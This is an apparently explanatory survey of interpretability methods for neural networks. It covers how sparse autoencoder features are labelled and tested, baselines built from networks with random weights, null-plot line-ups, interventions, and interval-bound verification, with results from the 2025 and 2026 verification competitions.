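Some neurons do have a consistent relation to certain words, but finding it requires looking beyond the sentences that activate them most. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups and counted how often a given word occurred in each group. Five unrelated counts would rise or fall steadily 1.7 per cent of the time, because 2 of their 120 possible orders do. In single collections, the counts rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs. They did so in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, whereas chance would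 give about one pair in 13 million if the collections were independent. Sentence length may account for part of this, since longer sentences contain more of most words.

### Why the strongest texts misdescribe the rest

The same problem can occur within one collection. Suppose a feature is active in 10,000 of the collection's texts, all about contests between two sides. 500 are about chess, with activations around 8, and 9,500 are about football matches, elections and lawsuits, with activations around 3. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the 20 strongest texts all have activations above about 9.7. A text from the second group would have to be more than six standard deviations above its group's average to make the list, so all 20 are about chess. A reader would label the feature "chess", although 95 per cent of the texts that activate it are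 about something else.

The histogram would show a large hump at 3 and a small one at 8. A reader could tell from it that the list covers only the small hump, but not what the texts in the large hump are about.

Strong activations change the layer's output more, so one could weight each text by its activation. Chess would still make up only 500 × 8 out of 32,500, or about 12 per cent.

#### Testing a label by prediction

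Researchers can test a label by prediction, as they did with synthetic images. Usually a second language model uses only the label to predict which new texts activate the feature, and its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score. The score depends heavily on which texts are in the test.

*autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes an early procedure in which each explanation is based on 5 of the 20 fragments that most activate the feature, then tested on 5 other strongly activating fragments and 5 random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses 2 of the most strongly activating texts, 2 drawn with probability proportional to their activation, and 10 random texts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) divides the texts that activate the feature into ten equal groups by activation strength,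 takes 10 from each, and adds 100 texts that don't activate it.

The table shows how the wrong label "chess" would perform in the example if a judge applied it perfectly. All the chess texts activate the feature, and the random texts almost never do.

| Test texts | Accuracy of "chess" | Accuracy of always answering "inactive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 strongest, 50 inactive | 100% | 50% |
| 2 strongest, 2 weighted by activation, 10 random | 87% | 71% |
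| 10 from each tenth of the active texts, 100 inactive | 52.5% | 50% |

Only the last test shows that the label is inadequate. The chess texts are all in the top tenth, where they make up half of the texts. About 5 of the 100 active test texts are therefore about chess, and the judge misses the other 95.

The person or model that writes the label also needs a wider sample. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labeler up to ten of the strongest texts and five from each quarter of the active ones. In the example, that would be about 11 texts on chess and 19 on other contests, enough to rule out "chess" as the label.

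According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labels based on the strongest texts are specific but miss much of the distribution, while labels based on the whole distribution are too broad. Testing a label on random texts where the feature is inactive may not reveal that it is too broad. For example, if a feature responds only to "Monday" but is labeled "days of the week", the label still predicts well because few random texts contain any weekday. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder cases, texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For the "Monday" feature, these could include texts about Tuesday.

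The test texts must also be new, because a label can fit accidental similarities among the texts that suggested it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its test texts from separate articles. Given the BERT result, it would be safer to take some from a different kind of source too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares labels across four collections and concludes that such choices account for most of the variation in interpretability scores.

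#### Texts outside the collection

The text that most activates a feature in a large collection may activate it far less than some other possible text would. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) used a model to write texts that activate a given feature. For 31 per cent of 512 features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than any passage in a collection of 10 million tokens. For 11 per cent, none of the eight activated the feature at all, so the method can't replace a search through real text.

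Writing new texts is also a way to test a label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined labels from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes displays of features. One label described third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit it did not activate the feature, which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. This is one of two cases selected to illustrate the paper's method, so it does not show how often published labels are wrong.

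### Features of a network with random weights

A good label does not show that the network learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the randomisation test for saliency maps to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each model:

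- the ordinary trained model;
- models with random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout or everywhere except in the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

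For each autoencoder, the researchers picked 100 features at random and had a language model label them. They then tested the model with a method called fuzzing, which gives it texts with some tokens marked and has it judge from the label whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

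In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. A high average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

The lists from the random networks look convincing. One feature responds to "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "Fest" in the names of festivals. A fourth responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the shaded words show that the passages share the string "Stark".

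#### Why random weights are enough

A random network with fixed weights turns each occurrence of "Stark" into the same vector at its input. Later layers scramble that vector but may leave it recognisable. Heap and colleagues give a simplified argument. If x is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ z_j·d_j with most z_j equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix M gives

Mx = Σ z_j·(M d_j).

The directions change, but the same few coefficients remain, so an autoencoder may still find them. In experiments with small artificial datasets, a random network with ReLUs also preserved this structure and may have added to it. These experiments do not show which effect matters more in language models.

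The control fits this explanation. It keeps all the trained weights but removes the link between a word and its vector, and the labels stop working.

#### What separates the trained models

Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They looked for a difference by measuring how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t in its strongest passages, the entropy is

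H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

Entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way. Some features of trained models had both high entropy and a high interpretability score. They responded to many different tokens and still had an accurate label, which makes them the best candidates for something learned.

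High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, since the control had the highest entropy and its labels were useless. The measure also uses only the passages that activate a feature most, so a feature that responds strongly to one word and weakly to related words would seem simpler than it is.

How much the scores of trained and random networks overlap also depends on the model. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored lower than random versions of larger Pythia models.

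### Replies and later baselines

Many features of random networks respond to a single token, which makes them easy to label. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed such features in their random network, in a passage Bloom quotes online. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reports that several researchers accept the result of Heap and colleagues but attribute part of it to the scoring procedure. The commenter also finds it unsurprising that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model. These points explain the high scores but don't make them better evidence of learning.

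*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high scores for a random version of GPT-2, and proposed a second check, which is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed and see whether the same features return. The features of the random GPT-2 did not. Reproducibility is therefore useful alongside the score, though a feature could also return every time because the text, rather than the model, makes it easy to find.

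*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The researcher computes the same statistic T for the real network and for B randomised ones, and then

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

If none of 19 randomised networks scores as high as the real one, p is 1/20. This result applies only to the chosen statistic, so a test on the average fuzzing score could miss the differences in entropy that Heap and colleagues found.

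#### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. They labelled each of 200 features using 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly, then tested the label on 50 texts that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 that don't. Average accuracy was 0.88 for this version, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

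Under this restriction, training can still move a decoder direction a long way towards a real property of the model. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that value, while two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Training could also change the encoder, which determines which texts activate a feature.

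Fixing the encoder's directions at random values is a stricter test of the labels, because training can then change only the threshold at which a feature becomes active. About 30 per cent of these features still scored above 0.7, which is too many to dismiss but far fewer than in the ordinary autoencoder.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so they could check the features against them. When all the directions were equally common, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth design, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, the fourth design found 43 per cent and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them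 among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

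## How a property seen in a picture can be tested

A random network can have features with convincing labels and saliency maps that outline the right object, so a picture that makes sense is weak evidence that anyone has understood the network. Leavitt and Morcos, who argue against relying on intuitions from such pictures, recommend four practices:

- Researchers should state specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The experiment should also be able to tell a property of the network from a property of the method that draws the picture.
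- The more intuitive a picture feels, the more they should distrust it. They should show how typical an example is and what the same method produces in a baseline case.
- They should measure where they can, because nobody can inspect enough networks and images by eye, and people who choose examples by eye tend to choose the ones that fit.
- If a method is supposed to help people understand a network, they should check that it does. Leavitt and Morcos cite one study in which saliency maps did not improve people's predictions of a network's answers, and another in which the maps helped only a little.

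### Turning an impression into a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this by rewriting one hypothesis several times. The first version is that neurons selective for a particular feature are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. The next version, that selective neurons exist, is testable, but finding some means little without knowing how many would exist by chance.

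A better version predicts that deleting selective neurons lowers test accuracy. The final version predicts that deleting neurons that respond to curves lowers accuracy on images of round objects, and that deleting more selective neurons lowers it more. It is also compared with a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by combinations of neurons. If the rival is correct, deleting such a combination should lower accuracy more than deleting single neurons.

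Leavitt and Morcos claim that the final version separates whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient. However, both of its experiments rely on deletion, and earlier in the same paper they point out that deleting single neurons from a trained network can't test sufficiency. Such deletion also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. They had tested this by training networks with a penalty on neurons that respond differently to different classes. The networks largely did without such neurons, and some performed better.

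An impression from a plot has to be reworded as a specific claim before it can be tested. "The cat region looks solid around this photograph" could become "changing each input number of this photograph by up to 1/255 never alters the label 'cat'". This claim specifies which inputs it covers, and a single image within that range with a different label would refute it.

### Hiding the real plot among null plots

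A researcher should first check that there is a pattern to explain. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) warn of apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random noise, and recommend the line-up to guard against it. A line-up hides the real plot among null plots, which are made from cases without the pattern. Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed this test in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (2009), and Goldstein and colleagues used it with 19 null plots to test their plot for the depression trial.

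If the pattern is absent (the null hypothesis), a viewer who has never seen the real plot picks it with probability 0.05. The plot serves as the test statistic and the viewer's judgement as the test. Buja and colleagues also suggest showing analysts a set of null plots beforehand, so that the analysts learn how much plots vary by chance. They call this the Rorschach protocol, after the inkblot test. *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models* (Cook, Hofmann and Majumder, 2013) sets up the line-up so that researchers can compare it directly with conventional tests.

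Course slides from CUSO (2015), a network of Swiss universities, include a plot that needs this check. Biologists had 40 measurements on each of 48 wasps of four types, and a two-dimensional projection separated the types. The projection came from linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups. With 40 variables and only 48 wasps, it would find such directions even in pure noise. A fitted combination of 40 random variables explains on average 40/47, or 85 per cent, of the variation in any pattern across 48 cases. One could make null plots by shuffling the type labels among the wasps and repeating the whole analysis each time.

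Extra viewers strengthen the test, but less than they would if they judged independently. Chance alone would lead four or more of ten independent viewers to the real plot only about once in 1,000 line-ups. Viewers of the same line-up are not independent, because with probability 0.05 the real plot is the most striking of the 20 by luck, and then all ten may pick it. Showing each viewer different null plots reduces this problem. If all ten viewers then pick the real plot, and they agree on what counts as striking, it is more striking than all 190 null plots (19 per viewer), so p is 1/191, or about 0.005.

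### Null plots for a neural network

The right null plot depends on the claim, as these examples show.

| Claim | Null plots |
| --- | --- |
| Training separated the digits in a map of a hidden layer | The same map from 19 untrained copies of the network |
| Wrong labels in the training data broke up the decision regions | Maps from 19 networks of the same design, trained on correct labels |
| The weekdays form a ring in calendar order | The same points with the seven names reassigned at random |

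A network with random weights is the easiest null case to make, but viewers may find it too easy to recognise. If its decision regions appear as a single colour, viewers will spot the trained network at once, whatever property the researcher is testing. Their success would show only that the trained network differs from a random one. A good null case resembles the trained network as closely as possible except in the property being tested.

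The researcher also has to select the null maps the same way as the real map. For example, if the real map was the most fragmented of 50, each null map should also be the most fragmented of 50.

Retraining a large network 19 times may take too much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists null cases that need less, such as randomising one block of layers or applying a random rotation to a layer's activations. A rotation mixes the neurons but keeps all distances between points. It can test the claim that single neurons have meanings, but not a claim about clusters, because the scatter plot would look the same.

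### The dead salmon

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, and found some that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. If someone tests 100 unrelated quantities at the 0.05 level, about five will appear significant by chance.

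*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a BERT language model that has random weights. Some principal components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative (p < 0.05, uncorrected). Correcting for the number of tests would remove this result.

Other false findings survive such a correction because the predictions behind them are far better than chance. The paper's examples use probes, simple models that predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. A linear probe on the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews much better than chance at every layer, but it did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. As with the "Stark" feature, the random layers probably leave individual words recognisable, and words such as "awful" are enough for a fair guess.

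For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of the trained network do better than the random ones. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already present in the word vectors.

A third test used a narrower null case to locate what training added. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The comparison models kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. After the random layers this fell to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers did slightly better and were clearly ahead by the last layer. A map of the world drawn from the last layer would therefore owe much of its accuracy to the word vectors and only a little to the layers after them.

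A network that does no better than its random versions may still have the property. BERT might represent sentiment in a way that a linear probe on averaged activations misses, and its advantage over the random networks did grow in the later layers. The paper also does not apply its requirements to exploratory work, since such work is meant to suggest hypotheses.

### Measuring on fresh samples

A line-up can show that a pattern is unlikely to be chance, but not how often it occurs. To find that out, a researcher has to choose a measure and apply it to new cases. Somepalli and colleagues did this by turning an impression from one plane into a reproducibility score averaged over 500 planes. The researcher should fix the measure before looking at the new cases, because if they try several and report the best, the result may be due to chance, as in the salmon study.

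Suppose that the property is "the network labels the image correctly", and that a researcher checks n inputs drawn at random from some distribution and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 10,000 the failure rate is below about 0.0003. A single failure would raise the limit to about 0.0005. To lower the limit to one in a million, the researcher needs about three million inputs without a failure. If the researcher finds a failure and someone repairs the network, the next test needs new inputs, because the repair may work only on the old ones.

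The limit holds only for the distribution from which the inputs were drawn. Suppose a network mislabels every photograph taken at night, and one photograph in 100,000 in the collection was taken at night. A sample of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no night photographs. The limit of 0.0003 on the failure rate is correct for the collection, but the network would mislabel every photograph from a camera that runs only at night.

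A low failure rate among random samples does not establish that a property holds everywhere. Gilmer and colleagues' network made no errors on 20 million points, yet nearly every point had an error close by. In many dimensions, random samples can miss even a large and simple set of failures. For example, if a photograph with 3,072 input numbers lies 0.25 from a flat decision boundary, fewer than one in 10¹⁹¹ random images from the ball of radius 0.5 around it lie beyond the boundary. An attack that follows the gradient could find a failure in a few steps.

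Anyone who wants to refute a universal claim should use computing time on attacks. But an attack that finds no counterexample gives no limit on the failure rate, because it does not draw its inputs at random.

### Interventions and known answers

A measure can show that a property is common without showing what produces it. Even if a probe does much better on a trained network than on random ones, the network may not use the information the probe finds. Researchers test whether it does by changing something inside the network and watching the output, as when they moved a language model's activations around the circle of weekdays. Leavitt and Morcos praise a study of image generators that found groups of units controlling whether objects such as windows and people appear in the generated picture. This is stronger evidence of what the units do than a correlation between them and the objects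 would have been.

Deleting one part of a network, the simplest intervention, can give the wrong answer when another part computes the same thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

Deleting A by setting it to 0 changes nothing, because B still carries the input. Deleting only B also changes nothing, so a researcher who deletes one unit at a time concludes that neither matters. A researcher who looks instead for the smallest part that can do the job finds either A or B and has no reason to prefer one. The solution is to set a unit to a value it would not otherwise have. When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units affect the output.

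Real networks may contain such spare parts. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that tracked the sentiment of text so well that it became known as the sentiment neuron, but deleting it hardly reduced the network's ability to detect sentiment. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal the spare parts.

Researchers can test a claim about a network with interventions. To test the method that produced the picture, they need a network for which they already know the right answer. This is why Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights and planted hospital tags in X-rays.

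### Proof by interval bounds

A universal claim about infinitely many inputs needs a proof. The basic technique is to work out the range of each number in the network, layer by layer, from the range of the inputs. Take the small network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at least −0.2.
2. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and at least −0.2.
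3. After the ReLU, each of the two units outputs between 0 and 0.2.
4. Their sum f is therefore between 0 and 0.4.

This proves that f is below 0.5 at every point of the square, including those a plotted grid would miss. It does not prove that f is below 0.3, which is also true because the actual maximum is 0.2.

The bound is too high because the calculation allows both units to reach 0.2 at once, but the first reaches it only when x₂ = 0.4 and the second only when x₂ = 0.6. Where both are active, x₂ cancels and f = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. An interval calculation that fails to prove a property therefore does not show that the property is false.

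#### Tightening the bound

One remedy is to cut the square into strips and bound f on each. With n equal strips along x₂, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2/n. Four strips give 0.25, which proves that f is below 0.3.

Another is to keep track of how the units depend on the inputs. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 0.2)/2. Replacing both units by this line gives

f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2 + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)/2 = x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

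Now x₂ cancels, and one calculation lowers the bound from 0.4 to 0.3, which is not quite enough to prove that f is below 0.3. Cutting the square at x₂ = 0.5 and fitting new lines in each half lowers the bound to 0.267, which proves it.

Dividing the input range is impractical for a photograph, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs gives 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Programs for larger networks can instead split on the units, treating a ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. The example has at most four cases, and they give the exact maximum of 0.2. A network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, but good bounds determine whether many of the units are active and resolve whole groups of cases at once. This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound.

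To prove that a photograph keeps the label "cat", the program computes a lower bound on the cat score minus each of the other scores across all permitted changes. If every lower bound is above zero, no permitted change produces an adversarial example.

### What verifiers handled in 2025 and 2026

Programs called verifiers search for such proofs and compete every year. A verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit. It can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or give no answer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) report the networks and properties, and the table lists some of them.

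| Task | Inputs that vary | Adjustable constants | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | Ten requirements on the advice to pilots |
| Safety of control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 per input number |
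| Convolutional networks for CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes |
| Image generators | 5 | 0.5 to 68 million | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | up to 150,528 | 138 million | The label survives changes to chosen pixels |

Other properties include monotonicity, for example that a larger input never gives a smaller output. A file format introduced in 2026 can also express properties that compare several runs of one network, or several networks.

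The difficulty of proving a property depends on how many inputs vary as well as on the size of the network. Some of the largest networks in the competition have only two or five varying inputs. A plotted plane through input space has two coordinates, so a claim about every point on it should be much easier to prove than the same claim across all 3,072 input dimensions.

An entry in the table does not mean that verifiers solved every case. In the main part of the 2025 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Those counts exclude VGG-16 and the vision transformers, which were in a separate track. The 2026 competition had 3,618 cases on 553 networks, and α,β-CROWN won again.

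The proofs also cover small regions or simplified networks. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another. The proofs for these networks allow a change of 1/255, an eighth of the 8/255 that attacks on CIFAR-10 often use. One set of tasks covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Developers trained several of the networks in ways that make proofs easier. In the chatbot safety task, the verifier examines a classifier with about 4,000 parameters, which receives 30 numbers that summarise a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces those numbers.

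For networks that are too large for exact methods, NNV, one of the competing tools, has a mode that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

#### Checking the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. The developers of vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. To catch bugs, the organisers include tasks with known answers. For one set, the designer turned 100 logical formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into networks. For another, α,β-CROWN's developers planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. Every property in that set is false, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

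One competitor, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and local search. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025 the organisers marked 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a counterexample, and at most five for any other tool. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to a millionth, the count rose to 437 for SobolBox and was at most 20 for any other tool.

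The borderline cases arise because computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample with fixed software, but they note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which no real network uses. A proof is safer if it leaves a margin, for example by showing that the cat score leads by at least 0.001 when the rounding error is much smaller.
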